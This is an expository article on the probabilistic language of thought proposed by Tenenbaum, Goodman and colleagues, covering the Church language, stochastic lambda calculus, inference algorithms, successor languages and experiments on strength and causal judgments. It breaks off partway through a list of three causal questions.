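# Joshua Tenenbaum and the probabilistic language of thought: Church and probabilistic programming

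## Why Tenenbaum and his colleagues describe knowledge as programs

Joshua Tenenbaum is a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how people reach good conclusions from little evidence. Since 2008 he and several co-authors, above all Noah Goodman, have argued that people's knowledge of the world is best described as a collection of probabilistic programs. A probabilistic program is a computer program that contains random choices, so running it many times produces a spread of results. On this view, a person's knowledge of the weather, team games or other people's motives has the structure of such programs. Given some evidence, the person should conclude whatever holds in the runs that agree with it.

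Tenenbaum and his colleagues make this argument in three joint works. *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2008) presented a programming language, named after the logician Alonzo Church, for writing probabilistic models. Tenenbaum is the last of the paper's five authors, and Goodman and Vikash Mansinghka are credited equally as first authors. *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, 2014) then built a theory of human concepts on the language. It came out first as a memo and in 2015 as a book chapter. The same three people reworked it as *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought* (Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum), a chapter in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, a 2024 book by Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and Tenenbaum.

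Goodman is first author on all three, so the ideas are not Tenenbaum's alone. Tenenbaum headed the MIT group that did most of the early work. In *Church Programming Language Part 1*, an MIT tutorial, Ullman said that Church came out of that group and had since developed independently elsewhere.

### The ideas behind the argument

A generative model describes the random steps that could have produced a situation. Someone who watches a colleague get up from her desk has a rough model of this kind in mind, in which the colleague first comes to want something, perhaps coffee, and then takes a route that leads to it. The model links the visible route to the hidden want.

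Conditioning updates such a model by keeping only the possibilities that fit the evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a person who looks out of the window in summer and sees grey clouds, which could mean an ordinary sunny day, rain or a nearby forest fire. Suppose, with invented figures, that out of 1,000 summer days 700 are sunny, 290 are rainy and 10 have a fire. These proportions are the prior, the probabilities before the person looks. Suppose also that grey clouds appear on one in ten of the sunny days and nine in ten of the others. Conditioning removes every day without grey clouds, which leaves 70 sunny days, 261 rainy ones and 9 with a fire. The new proportions are the posterior, in which the probability of rain has risen from 29 percent to about 77 percent (261 out of 340). By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability P(h | d) of a hypothesis h given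 data d is proportional to P(d | h) × P(h), the probability of the data under the hypothesis times the prior, which is the same calculation in symbols.

A Bayesian network is a generative model in the form of a graph. For example, if rain and a sprinkler can both wet the grass, the graph has nodes for rain, the sprinkler and wet grass, an arrow from each cause to wet grass, and numbers for how strongly each cause works. A person who finds the grass wet can reason back along the arrows to rain as a possible cause. The modeller fixes a finite list of nodes in advance.

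The last idea, the language of thought, comes from philosophy. Jerry Fodor proposed in 1975 that people think in an inner code whose elements combine by rules, as words combine into sentences. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give the standard example that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Fodor's theory explains this easily, because both thoughts use the same parts.

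### From symbols and networks to programs

Goodman and colleagues start from two properties of thought: it is productive, meaning that people can apply what they know to an endless range of new situations, and graded, meaning that people believe things to a greater or lesser degree. Their example is tug-of-war. When one team beats another, a spectator has some reason to think that any given winner is stronger than any given loser, and more reason if the teams have two members each than if they have eight. If the loser of a one-on-one match goes on to beat three other people, the winner of that match starts to look strong compared with players in general. If it then turns out that the loser was not trying in the first match, that impression weakens. These conclusions are graded, and the spectator can draw them about any players, in teams of any size.

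Classical symbolic systems, which reason by applying logical rules, provide the productivity but traditionally deal only in certainties. *A grand unified theory of AI*, a 2010 MIT News article on Goodman's work, illustrates the problem with the rule "birds can fly". Given that rule and the fact that a cassowary is a bird, a logical system concludes that cassowaries can fly. A sensible person would conclude only that they probably can, and would change her mind on learning that a cassowary can weigh almost 200 pounds.

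Neural networks and Bayesian networks, by contrast, handle weak and noisy evidence well, but only over a fixed, finite set of variables, according to Goodman and his co-authors. A Bayesian network for a tug-of-war match between Bob and Mary has a node for each player's strength, but no node for Alice if she joins in. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), including Tenenbaum, repeat the point for reasoning about other people, saying that no single Bayesian network can cover situations with different numbers of people. A modeller can draw a new network for each match, but then the general knowledge of tug-of-war used to draw it is in the modeller's head and not in any of the networks.

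This holds by definition for Bayesian networks, but it now looks less convincing for neural networks. Griffiths, who was once Tenenbaum's doctoral student, and his co-authors argue that modern language models are productive by the same tests that psychologists apply to people. Even GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave about 67 percent of its sentences a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data had. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) defends the older view that networks still lack human-like compositionality. It also restates Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's fallback position from 1988 that if a network merely implements a symbol system, psychologists should study the symbols.

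There is now some evidence for symbols inside neural networks. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced the internal vectors of language models with vectors from an explicit equation that pairs each element with a role, such as a noun with the role of subject. The models' behaviour stayed largely the same. They could also edit a model's vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. These results mean that one can no longer argue for programs just by ruling out neural networks. Programs are one way to get both properties, so the case for them has to rest on their other merits.

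To get both, they first describe a process without randomness as a series of steps, each a small function whose output feeds the next. For example, a bus leaves the depot, drives to the bridge, then drives on to the square, and its arrival time is the sum of the parts. They then replace one fixed number, the time to the bridge, with a random draw, so that the description defines a probability distribution over arrival times. The parts and their order stay the same, and the modeller can still reuse and recombine them. In the 2024 chapter, Goodman and colleagues compare a program of this kind to a specification for building infinitely many different Bayesian networks, which is the general knowledge that each network alone lacks.

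### The hypothesis, in 2015 and in 2024

The probabilistic language of thought hypothesis, or PLoT, applies this to the mind. In its informal version, from 2015, concepts combine like the parts of a language and carry probabilistic knowledge, which is why people can extend them to new situations and use them to reason and learn. The formal version is "Concepts are stochastic functions." A stochastic function's output can vary at random for the same input. For instance, a simple (and biologically false) concept of eye colour could be a function that takes a person and usually returns the eye colour of a randomly chosen parent.

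By 2024 the hypothesis was stricter. The informal version now describes the knowledge as generative, so a concept must help explain how situations arise, not only record which things tend to go together. It also defines a concept's content by its role in a larger system for modelling the world, and it requires that system to be recursive, which means that a definition may refer to itself. The formal version now describes concepts as stochastic functions "in a universal probabilistic programming language", which makes universality part of the hypothesis rather than part of the background, as it was in 2015.

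### The stochastic lambda calculus

To say what universality amounts to, the 2024 chapter uses the stochastic lambda calculus, a minimal mathematical model of computation with randomness in it. It has only four kinds of term:

- a variable, such as x;
- a function, written (λ(x) M), which takes an input x and carries out the computation M;
- an application, (M N), which gives N to the function M as its input;
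- a choice, (M ⊕ N), which turns into M or N with equal probability.

The first three make up the ordinary lambda calculus, which Alonzo Church invented and which can express anything a computer can compute. Even numbers and truth values can be built from these three. For example, "true" can be the function that takes two inputs and returns the first, and "false" the one that returns the second.

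Computing means rewriting a term until no more rewriting is possible. The term ((0 ⊕ 1) ⊕ 1) ends as 0 only if both choices pick the left side, so it yields 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4. A path with C random choices has probability 2^(−C), and the probability of a result is the sum over all the finite paths that lead to it. If the probabilities of all results add up to 1, the term represents a probability distribution. They can add up to less than 1 because some programs have a nonzero probability of never stopping.

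In the ordinary calculus, the order of rewriting doesn't affect the final result, but with random choices it can. Suppose a function compares its input with itself, and the input is the random choice (0 ⊕ 1). If the choice is made first, the function compares 0 with 0 or 1 with 1 and always returns "true". If the unresolved choice is first copied into both places, the two copies can turn out different, and the function can return "false". Tenenbaum and his colleagues therefore adopt the convention that inputs are evaluated before a function receives them.

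The central theorem is that, for every computable distribution, this calculus has a term that represents it. A distribution is computable if there is a procedure that, given a possible result x and a number n, returns the nth binary digit of the probability of x. The converse also holds, since one can compute the probabilities of any term that represents a distribution by listing its paths. Goodman and colleagues state the general theorem without proof, but they give a short proof for the case of a single weighted coin.

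Fair flips are enough to simulate a coin that lands "true" with probability p. A number a drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 is smaller than p with probability p, so the procedure only has to determine whether a < p. Each binary digit of a is itself a fair flip, so the procedure can generate the digits one at a time, comparing each with the matching digit of p. If the two agree, it goes on to the next digit. If they differ, it stops and returns "true" when a has the 0, because a is then smaller than p, and "false" when a has the 1.

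Exactly one path stops at digit n, the one on which all earlier digits matched, and it has probability 2^(−n). On that path, the procedure returns "true" only if the nth digit of p is 1. The total probability of "true" is the sum of 2^(−n) over the places where p has a 1, which equals p by the definition of binary notation. For example, 1/3 is 0.010101... in binary, and no fixed number of fair flips can produce that probability. The procedure can return "true" at the second digit, the fourth, the sixth and so on, so the probability of "true" is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3. The procedure needs two flips on average.

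The language's four kinds of term are enough to express conditioning. A function can draw a sample from a model, check it against the evidence, and call itself again if the check fails. The samples that pass follow the posterior distribution.

### What universality implies about minds

The theorem gives no reason to think that the mind stores knowledge as terms of the calculus. It shows only that if some computable probabilistic model describes what a person knows, a term of the calculus describes it too. Python with a random-number generator is just as expressive. By the theorem itself, so is a bare procedure that lists the binary digits of each probability, though nobody would propose it as a theory of concepts. Experiments can't count against universality either, because whatever judgments people make, if any computable model fits them, some program does. An experiment can show only that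 a particular program, with particular functions and numbers in it, is wrong about people.

Goodman and colleagues give two reasons for describing knowledge as programs. Programs make explicit the steps by which a situation comes about, and they combine easily, whereas combining distributions directly requires integration. Goodman and colleagues add that programs provide a single framework. Grammars cannot be expressed as graphical models such as Bayesian networks, or graphical models as grammars, and a theory of the mind is weak if it needs a new formalism for each ability.

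The best of these reasons seems to be that programs have explicit steps. People judge what would have happened if one ball had not hit another, which requires going back to a step, changing it and running the rest again. A list of probabilities has no steps to go back to. The other two reasons are at least partly about convenience for the modeller, who may well want one notation even if the mind uses several.

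Tenenbaum's recent work leans towards several specialised languages of thought instead of one general-purpose language. Chandra and colleagues propose that each language has the theory of its domain built into its vocabulary and rules. Their example is memo, a real programming language for modelling how people reason about one another, with constructs such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". A person's general understanding of other minds corresponds to the language, and thinking about one social situation corresponds to writing a program in it. Because such a language is restricted, its programs are shorter and faster and cannot contain certain errors, but it is of little use for anything else.

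Tenenbaum and his colleagues also want to describe a three-year-old who cannot yet represent false beliefs, and they do so by varying the language. This is still a theory of probabilistic programs, but its psychological claims are about what a language makes easy to express or leaves out. The 2024 chapter includes a milder version of this idea. When people learn a new concept, they can express with a short program what used to take a long one, although they can express no more in principle than before. The universality theorem does not bear on these differences.

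Tenenbaum and his colleagues limit the hypothesis to the knowledge people reason with and the inferences that knowledge supports. It does not cover the mental processes that carry out those inferences, or the neurons. An obvious objection is that guessing and checking can take impossibly long. Goodman and colleagues conceded in the Church paper that the language's flexibility makes inference require much more computation, and Chater told MIT News in 2010 that Church programs were too computationally intensive to serve as general simulators of the mind. But slow algorithms do not refute the hypothesis, because it does not claim that people reason by running Church's algorithms.

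But evidence for a hypothesis that leaves out processes and neurons has to come mainly from the judgments people make. Griffiths and colleagues argue that the familiar patterns in behaviour can no longer distinguish a mind that works with symbols from a network that approximates one.

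## Writing and running a model in Church

Church takes its notation from Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. Each operation goes in parentheses, with its name first, so `(+ 1 2)` adds 1 and 2. Goodman and Tenenbaum's online textbook, *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, has an editor that runs Church in a web browser, where readers can try the programs below.

### Random choices and mem

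The simplest random operation is `flip`. `(flip 0.7)` returns true 70 percent of the time, `(flip)` returns true half the time, and each call is independent of the others. `(gaussian 10 3)` returns a number from a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation (SD) 3, so about two thirds of its results lie between 7 and 13. These operations combine as ordinary ones do. For example, `(and (flip) (flip))` is true a quarter of the time.

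`define` gives something a name, and `lambda` makes a function, as λ does in the lambda calculus. A first attempt at a model of eye colour could be:

```
(define eye-color
  (lambda (person) (if (flip) 'blue 'brown)))
```

The quote mark makes a symbol, a bare label that is equal only to itself. `(eye-color 'bob)` therefore returns either `'blue` or `'brown`. The trouble is that a second call tosses the coin again, so Bob's eyes can change colour in the middle of a run. Church's remedy is `mem`, short for memoization, which stores a function's first result for each input:

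```
(define eye-color
  (mem (lambda (person) (if (flip) 'blue 'brown))))
```

Now the first call for Bob fixes his eye colour for the rest of the run, and Alice gets her own toss. In ordinary programming, memoization only saves time, because the function would have returned the same value anyway, but in Church it changes what the program means. Goodman and colleagues pointed out in the 2008 paper that two calls to `flip` return the same value half the time, while two calls to a memoized `flip` always do.

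With `mem`, the modeller also doesn't have to list people in advance, as she would in a Bayesian network. The definition covers anyone, and a run creates Bob's eye colour only when something in the program refers to it.

### The tug-of-war program

The 2024 chapter by Goodman and colleagues builds its tug-of-war model from the same parts. In slightly rearranged form, the program is:

```
(define strength
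  (mem (lambda (player) (gaussian 10 3))))

(define lazy
  (mem (lambda (player match) (flip 0.1))))

(define (pull player match)
  (if (lazy player match)
      (/ (strength player) 2)
      (strength player)))

(define (total team match)
  (sum (map (lambda (player) (pull player match)) team)))

(define (beats team1 team2 match)
  (> (total team1 match) (total team2 match)))
```

Each player has a strength, which stays the same from match to match because `strength` takes only the player as input. `lazy` takes the match as well, so a player has a separate 10 percent chance of being lazy in each match. A lazy player pulls with half their strength. `map` computes each team member's pull, `sum` adds them, and the team with the larger total wins. The program does not fix the number of players, teams or matches.

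The *Generative models* chapter of the textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* uses different numbers, with a mean strength of 0, an SD of 1, and players who are lazy a quarter of the time. Half of the players then have negative strength. Laziness halves a player's strength, which brings a negative value closer to zero, so these players help their team by being lazy. With a mean of 10 and an SD of 3, fewer than one player in 2,000 has negative strength, so this rarely happens.

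### Asking about Bob

The program so far only generates imaginary tournaments. To reason from evidence, the modeller wraps it in `query`, which has three parts: the definitions, the question and the evidence. Suppose Bob and Mary have beaten Sue and Bill, and the question is how strong Bob is:

```
(query
  ...the definitions above...
  (strength 'bob)
  (beats '(bob mary) '(sue bill) 'match-1))
```

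Each call returns one sample from the posterior distribution of Bob's strength. Without any evidence the average is 10. With this win, according to Goodman and colleagues, it is about 11. If Bob wins in a team of three against a team of six, it is about 13.

One can check the first figure by hand by leaving out laziness. Let D be the winning team's total strength minus the losing team's. Before conditioning on the win, D has a mean of 0. The four players' strengths are independent, each with a variance of 3² = 9, so D has a variance of 36 and an SD of 6. Bob's strength is one of the terms in D, so their covariance is 9. The win means that D is positive, and the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero has an average of 0.798 SDs. Each SD of D adds 9/6 points to Bob's expected strength, which is therefore 10 + (9/6)(0.798) = 11.2. Including laziness lowers this to about 11, because the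 win may be due to a lazy opponent.

In the match of three against six, D has a mean of 30 − 60 = −30. Nine players contribute a variance of 81, so the SD is 9. Bob's team wins only if D is at least 3.33 SDs above its mean, and the average D among such wins is about 3.6 SDs above it. Each SD now adds 9/9 = 1 point to Bob's expected strength, which brings it to 13.6. The full model gives 13, and the gap is again due to laziness, because the upset is evidence for lazy opponents as well as for a strong Bob. In the full model, an average of 0.6 of the six opponents are lazy before the result is known, and about 1.8 afterwards.

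The question and the evidence can be any expressions the language allows. Goodman and colleagues ask, for example, how strong Bob is if he and Mary beat Jane and Jim, and Jane is more than twice as strong as Mary. The model has no definition for one player being twice as strong as another, but the modeller can write that comparison into the evidence without changing the model.

### Rejection sampling and its cost

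The simplest way to carry out a query is rejection sampling, which reruns the definitions until the evidence holds. The *Conditioning* chapter of *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* uses this procedure to define what `query` means. Other algorithms are then correct if they produce the same distribution of answers.

How long this takes depends on how surprising the evidence is. Bob and Mary beat Sue and Bill in half of all runs, so 1,000 samples take about 2,000 runs. Without laziness, a team of three beats a team of six in only about one run in 2,300, so 1,000 samples take about 2.3 million runs. Laziness raises the rate to about one run in 600, but 1,000 samples still take about 600,000 runs, even when the evidence is a single match. Each further surprising result makes fitting runs rarer. Practically no run will ever fit evidence such as "Bob's strength is exactly 12", so the method fails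 there even when the conditional distribution is well defined.

An alternative is to list every possible run and add up the probabilities of those that fit the condition. The *Algorithms for inference* chapter of *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* compares the two methods on a program that draws three digits, given that at least two of them are 1. Each digit is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so about one run in 36 fits. If the probability of a 1 falls to 0.01, only about one run in 3,400 fits, and rejection sampling becomes impractical. Listing takes the same time in both cases because there are still eight combinations. But every extra digit doubles the number of combinations, and thirty digits have more than a billion. Bob's strength can be any number on a continuous scale, so its possible values can't all be listed.

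### Metropolis-Hastings

For harder cases the Church paper adapted the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics. Instead of starting afresh each time, it makes small changes to a run that already fits the evidence. For the tug-of-war program it goes like this:

1. Start with a run in which Bob's team wins, and keep a full record of it, including every random choice. The paper's term for this record is a computation trace.
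2. Pick one random choice and propose a new value for it. For instance, Bob's strength might go from 12 to 9.
3. Update whatever depends on that choice, here Bob's pull, the team's total and the result. If the choice decides which part of the program runs next, drop the random choices in the old part and make new ones in the other.
4. Accept or reject the change. If Bob's team now loses, go back to the old trace. If it still wins, accept with a probability given by the formula below.
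5. Repeat, and write down Bob's strength every so often.

The probability of accepting a move from trace x to trace x′ is the smaller of 1 and

p(x′) q(x′→x) / p(x) q(x→x′).

Here p is the product of the probabilities of all the random choices in a trace, and q is the probability of proposing the move. If the proposal is a small step from the current value, equally likely to go up or down, the two q terms cancel. A strength of 9 is closer to the mean than 12 and so has a higher prior probability density, so the algorithm always accepts a step from 12 to 9 if the team still wins. It accepts the reverse step about 85 percent of the time, the ratio of the two densities. In the long run, the algorithm therefore visits each strength in proportion to its posterior probability.

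If the proposal is instead a fresh draw from the original bell curve, everything in the formula cancels, and the algorithm accepts any new strength for Bob that preserves the win.

In the 2024 chapter's code, 1,000 samples take 100,000 of these small steps. Each trace closely resembles the one before, so the samples can take a long time to cover the whole distribution. *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* illustrates this with a random walk over the letters a, b, c and d, which should spend equal time on each. At each step, the walk has only a 4 percent chance of switching between the first two letters and the last two. A walk that starts at a has a 72 percent chance of being on a or b after ten steps, and a 54 percent chance after thirty. A query has the same problem when the evidence has two very different explanations with few acceptable steps between them.

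The method also did not work for every program in 2008. Finding a first trace that fits the evidence can be as hard as rejection sampling, and Goodman and colleagues left that problem for later. They had not yet implemented the method for programs with `mem`, so it could not have run the tug-of-war program above.

### Unknown categories and other people's choices

The Church paper introduced a variant of `mem` called DPmem, named after the Dirichlet process, a tool from statistics. A function with DPmem sometimes reuses an earlier result and sometimes produces a new one. As Goodman, O'Donnell and Tenenbaum explain in *Non-parametric models*, after N calls the probability that the next call makes a new draw is α/(N + α), where the modeller sets α. With α = 1, the tenth call makes a new draw one time in ten. Otherwise it returns an earlier result, and results that have come up more often are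 more likely to be returned. If α is 0, DPmem is the same as `mem`.

This is useful when the number of categories is unknown. If the function produces category labels, the program can always create a new label, but it tends to reuse existing ones. In one of the chapter's examples, the model uses a partial record of which of six people talk to each other to sort them into two groups, although the modeller never specified the number of groups.

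A modeller can also put one `query` inside another to represent a person reasoning about someone else's reasoning. In an example from the *Inference about inference* chapter of *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, Sally uses a vending machine with two buttons. Button a gives a bagel 90 percent of the time and a cookie the rest of the time. Button b is broken and gives either with equal probability. The problem is to infer which food Sally wants, given that she presses b.

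The inner query represents Sally's choice of a button, given that it gets her the food she wants. If she wants a cookie, she presses b with probability 0.5/(0.1 + 0.5), or 83 percent. If she wants a bagel, she presses b with probability 0.5/(0.9 + 0.5), or 36 percent. The outer query represents an observer who sees the press and infers her goal. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she wants a cookie is now 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or 70 percent. The broken button favours neither food, but the observer still learns something from the press because a person who wanted a bagel would probably have pressed a.

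Nesting queries multiplies the computation needed for inference. If one run in 1,000 fits the evidence at each level, rejection sampling needs about 1,000 inner runs for each of about 1,000 outer runs, or about a million inner runs for a single sample.

### Can faster algorithms solve the problem?

Goodman and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that their implementation was not yet efficient enough for typical machine learning. Better software could make it faster, but even approximate Bayesian inference is intractable in general.

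A method that quickly estimated probabilities to within less than 1/4 for every program would also quickly solve a class of logic puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. To encode one of these puzzles, a program flips a fair coin for each of the puzzle's many true-or-false variables, and one more coin called the switch. The evidence is that one of two things happened: either the switch is true and the other coins solve the puzzle, or the switch is false and all the other coins are true. If the puzzle has no solution, only the second case is possible, so the probability that the switch is true is 0. If the puzzle has k solutions, each is as likely as the single outcome in the second case, so the probability is k/(k + 1), which is at least 1/2. An estimate that is off by less than 1/4 therefore reveals whether the puzzle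 has a solution.

This is a more serious objection to the probabilistic language of thought than the slowness of Church, because the limit applies to any algorithm, including whatever the brain uses. The hypothesis can still be true if the programs behind everyday thinking are mostly easy cases, or if people do badly on the hard ones. Both seem plausible to some extent, since guessing who is strong at tug-of-war is much easier than solving a large logic puzzle. But then the theory has to explain which programs people can run, and the universality of the language doesn't explain that.

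### The languages after Church

Church's designers wanted modellers to be able to run any program without writing inference code for it. Later languages partly gave this up in exchange for speed. Venture, which Mansinghka and others presented in 2014, introduced programmable inference, which lets users choose and combine inference methods for different parts of a model. Gen, from an MIT group that Mansinghka leads, took this further and lets users combine neural networks with inference in a model. According to Gen's website, neural networks give fast answers but can be inaccurate on unfamiliar data, while inference in a model is slower but needs no retraining. In a tug-of-war model, for instance, a network could propose plausible strengths and a Metropolis-Hastings step could correct them.

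Pyro, a Python library, can train a neural network to approximate the posterior, so that much of the computation happens before the evidence arrives. WebPPL is a descendant of Church based on JavaScript, the programming language used in web pages, and its main advantage is convenience. Goodman and colleagues say that the textbook's simple algorithms for Church and WebPPL are far from the most efficient and are not meant for large problems.

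The most important recent change is the use of graphics processors (GPUs), which can do the same calculation on many numbers at once. In *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference*, Becker, Huot and colleagues (2026) presented GenJAX, which brings Gen's approach to GPUs. One of its methods resembles the old guess-and-check, but it weights each guess by how well it fits the evidence instead of keeping or discarding it. The running time stayed almost constant as they increased the number of guesses, until the GPU reached capacity. In a harder test, they reconstructed the earlier state of a 512-by-512 board in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. Their final program ran in milliseconds on a consumer GPU.

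These results make large models much more practical, but the researchers designed the inference algorithms for these tests themselves. In an MIT thesis, *Probabilistic Programming over Heterogeneous Language and Hardware Targets*, Rojas Collins adds that users still have to choose between the flexibility of the original Gen, which runs in Julia, and the speed of GenJAX. Pyro seems to be giving way to NumPyro, a lighter version that also runs on GPUs. In mid-2026, the newest release on piwheels' *pyro-ppl* page was from June 2024, while PyPI's *NumPyro* page described NumPyro as under active development.

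### Probabilistic Models of Cognition

The textbook is still the natural place to start learning to write such models. It covers intuitive physics, concept learning, causal reasoning, social cognition and language understanding. Nearly every idea comes with a short program that readers can change and run on the page, and the book includes exercises. It is free and open source.

The first edition of *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* uses Church. Goodman and Tenenbaum wrote it with help from Timothy O'Donnell, Andreas Stuhlmüller, Tomer Ullman, John McCoy, Long Ouyang and Julius Cheng. Goodman and Tenenbaum's second edition (2016) covers the same subjects in WebPPL. Goodman edited it, and the other contributors are Tenenbaum, Daphna Buchsbaum, Joshua Hartshorne, Robert Hawkins, O'Donnell and Michael Henry Tessler.

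The first edition suits readers who want to follow the 2008 paper or the 2024 chapter, because its code is in the same language. The second is better for most newcomers, particularly those who know some JavaScript. Neither teaches the GPU tools, so a reader with a large dataset will also need Gen or NumPyro. The *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* page from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines lists two other online books that use WebPPL. One, by Goodman and Stuhlmüller, explains how probabilistic programming languages work internally. The other, by Owain Evans and others, covers modelling people who plan with limited time and biased judgment.

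## Testing whether people reason this way

The tug-of-war program gives a number for Bob's strength, which psychologists can compare with people's judgments. They fix the program first, because a modeller who could write a new one for each pattern of evidence could fit almost any judgments. Then they choose many patterns, run a query on each to get a prediction, and ask people to judge the same cases.

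Two figures summarise how well the predictions and the judgments agree. The correlation, r, is 1 if plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear trend. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the typical size of the gap between a prediction and the corresponding judgment.

### Ping-pong tournaments

Tobias Gerstenberg and Goodman ran a test of this kind in 2012, which Goodman and colleagues describe in their 2015 chapter. The test used the tug-of-war definitions, but participants reasoned about ping-pong. In Experiment 1, 30 people each saw the results of 20 tournaments of three matches. Eight tournaments had single players and twelve had teams of two, with new players in every tournament. After seeing the results, participants rated player A's strength on a slider from "very weak" to "very strong".

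The table gives four of the single-player patterns, with the estimates that follow from the program's definitions. An average player has a strength of 10.

| Results of the three matches | Estimate of A's strength |
|---|---|
| A beats B three times | 11.7 |
| A beats B, and B beats C and D | 12.3 |
| A beats B, and B loses to C and D | 11.0 |
| A beats B, C and D | 12.9 |

If A wins once against an unknown opponent B, A's estimated strength is about 11.5. If B then beats C and D, A's win becomes more impressive, as in the tug-of-war example, and the estimate rises to 12.3. If B loses to C and D instead, B is probably weak and A's win counts for less. Beating B three times adds little to beating B once, because B may be a weak player.

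If nobody were ever lazy, A's estimated strength would be 13.1 whether A beat all three opponents or beat only B, who had beaten C and D, because A would have to be the strongest of the four in both cases. The estimates differ when players can be lazy. B may have been lazy in the one match against A, but one opponent's laziness can't explain wins over all three.

In the team tournaments, people also have to work out which teammate deserves the credit for a win. In one, A wins three times with the same partner, so the partner may be the strong one. In another, four players form every possible pairing, and A's side always wins. Half of all the tournaments repeat the other half with the results reversed, so that A loses.

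Gerstenberg and Goodman standardized the predictions and each person's ratings to a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. The predictions closely matched the average ratings (r = 0.98, RMSE = 0.19). The median correlation with individual participants was 0.92, so the close fit is not just a result of averaging.

In Experiment 2, 20 people rated players in ten single-player tournaments. A truthful commentator then revealed that one player had been lazy in one match, and participants rated player A again. Modeling this only requires adding a line such as `(lazy 'b 'match-1)` to the evidence. If B beat C and D but was lazy against A, the estimate of A's strength falls from 12.3 to about 10.7. If A beat B three times and B was lazy only in the second match, the estimate stays at about 11.7, because the other two wins still count. The model's predictions again closely matched the average ratings (r = 0.97,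 RMSE = 0.29), with a median individual correlation of 0.86.

### How much the ping-pong results show

The correlations may be less impressive than they look. Across the eight single-player tournaments of Experiment 1, a crude rule based only on whether A won or lost would correlate at about 0.94 with the program's predictions. Gerstenberg and Goodman reversed the scores for the tournaments that A lost, so that high numbers meant "very strong" when A won and "very weak" when A lost. Reversing them before calculating the correlations would remove the problem, but the chapter does not make clear whether they did so.

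The instructions also stated the program's main assumptions, which were that a player's strength never changes and that each player has a 10 percent chance of playing below full strength in any match. The experiments therefore test whether people can reason from these assumptions, not whether they would make them unprompted. The samples of 30 and 20 people were small, but the high individual correlations make it less likely that a few unusual participants produced the result.

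A good fit also doesn't show how people reach their answers, because they could get similar results by keeping a tally, without simulating anything. Suppose someone gives A one point for each different opponent A beat, adds half a point for every other match those opponents won, and subtracts half a point for every other match they lost. The patterns in the table then score 1, 2, 0 and 3 points, and these scores correlate with the program's estimates at more than 0.99.

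I built that rule from the table alone, using nothing about people, and it would need additions to handle teams and the commentator. The program handles both with its existing definitions. That makes it a better summary of what people conclude from different kinds of evidence, but people could reach those conclusions without anything like a program in their heads. The study did not test any rival account on the same ratings, whereas the later Model Olympics experiments compare programs with language models.

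### Billiard balls and what would have happened

Experiments on causal judgment are a stronger test, because some use pairs of cases for which a class of rival theories predicts the same judgment. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (2021), Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues showed participants short videos in which billiard ball A hits ball B, and B then goes through a gate or misses it. Participants judged whether A caused B to go through, prevented it from doing so, or did neither. The theory is that people compare what happened with what would have happened without A.

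A program can work this out in three steps:

1. Condition on what actually happened, to estimate anything the observer could not see directly.
2. Intervene in that run, for example by taking ball A away just before the collision.
3. Rerun everything that depends on the change, and check whether B goes through the gate.

The second step is an intervention, which changes only one thing and leaves the past as it was. An ordinary query for runs without a collision could instead return runs in which B started somewhere else.

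People can't be sure where B would have gone, so the model adds a little random noise to B's direction at each moment after the change. It runs the simulation many times and estimates the probability that A made a difference from the share of runs in which the outcome changes. This probability is written P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(A)), where S is everything that happened in the video, e is the actual outcome and e′ is the outcome without A. In one video, B misses the gate. With A removed, B goes through in 572 of 1,000 simulations, so the probability that A made a difference is about 57 percent.

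The most informative videos come in pairs in which the balls move identically. In one pair, A knocks B through the gate. One video has a brick that would have blocked B without A. In the other, the brick is in a slightly different place, and B would have gone through anyway. Participants were much more likely to call A the cause when the brick would have blocked B.

Another pair of videos includes a teleport, which moves B from an entrance to an exit elsewhere on the table. B misses the gate in both videos. When the teleport is on, B would have gone through it and into the gate if A had not been there, and participants judged that A prevented this. When the teleport is off, B would have missed the gate even without A, and participants judged that A did not prevent anything.

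Some theories explain causal judgments by what actually happened, such as the force that one object passes to another. These theories must predict the same judgment for both videos in a pair, so they cannot be the whole explanation. This conclusion does not depend on a high correlation, and it fits the idea that people can go back to a step in a process, change it and work out what would have happened.

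In this experiment, 82 people watched 18 videos. They made causal judgments in one block and, in another, judged whether B would have gone through without A. Gerstenberg and colleagues set the model's noise level to match the judgments about what would have happened. The model correlated with those judgments at r = 0.96, compared with 0.86 for a simulation without noise. With the same noise level, it predicted the causal judgments with r = 0.92.

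When people judged what would have happened without A before they judged causes, their answers predicted their average causal judgments almost perfectly (r = 0.99). But they had watched each video replayed without A, which may have prompted them to think about causes this way. When the causal judgments came first, the correlation was 0.92, which is better evidence of what people do unprompted.

### When there are two possible causes

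Asking whether the outcome would have changed is not always enough. Suppose B hits A, and A hits a third ball, E, into the gate. People hold A partly responsible, even though B would have hit E in directly if A had not been there.

To deal with such cases, the 2021 model combines three questions about each ball:

- Whether: would the outcome have been different without this ball?
- How: would a tiny change in its starting position have changed exactly when or where E arrived?
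- Sufficiency: would this ball have made the difference if the other possible cause had been absent?

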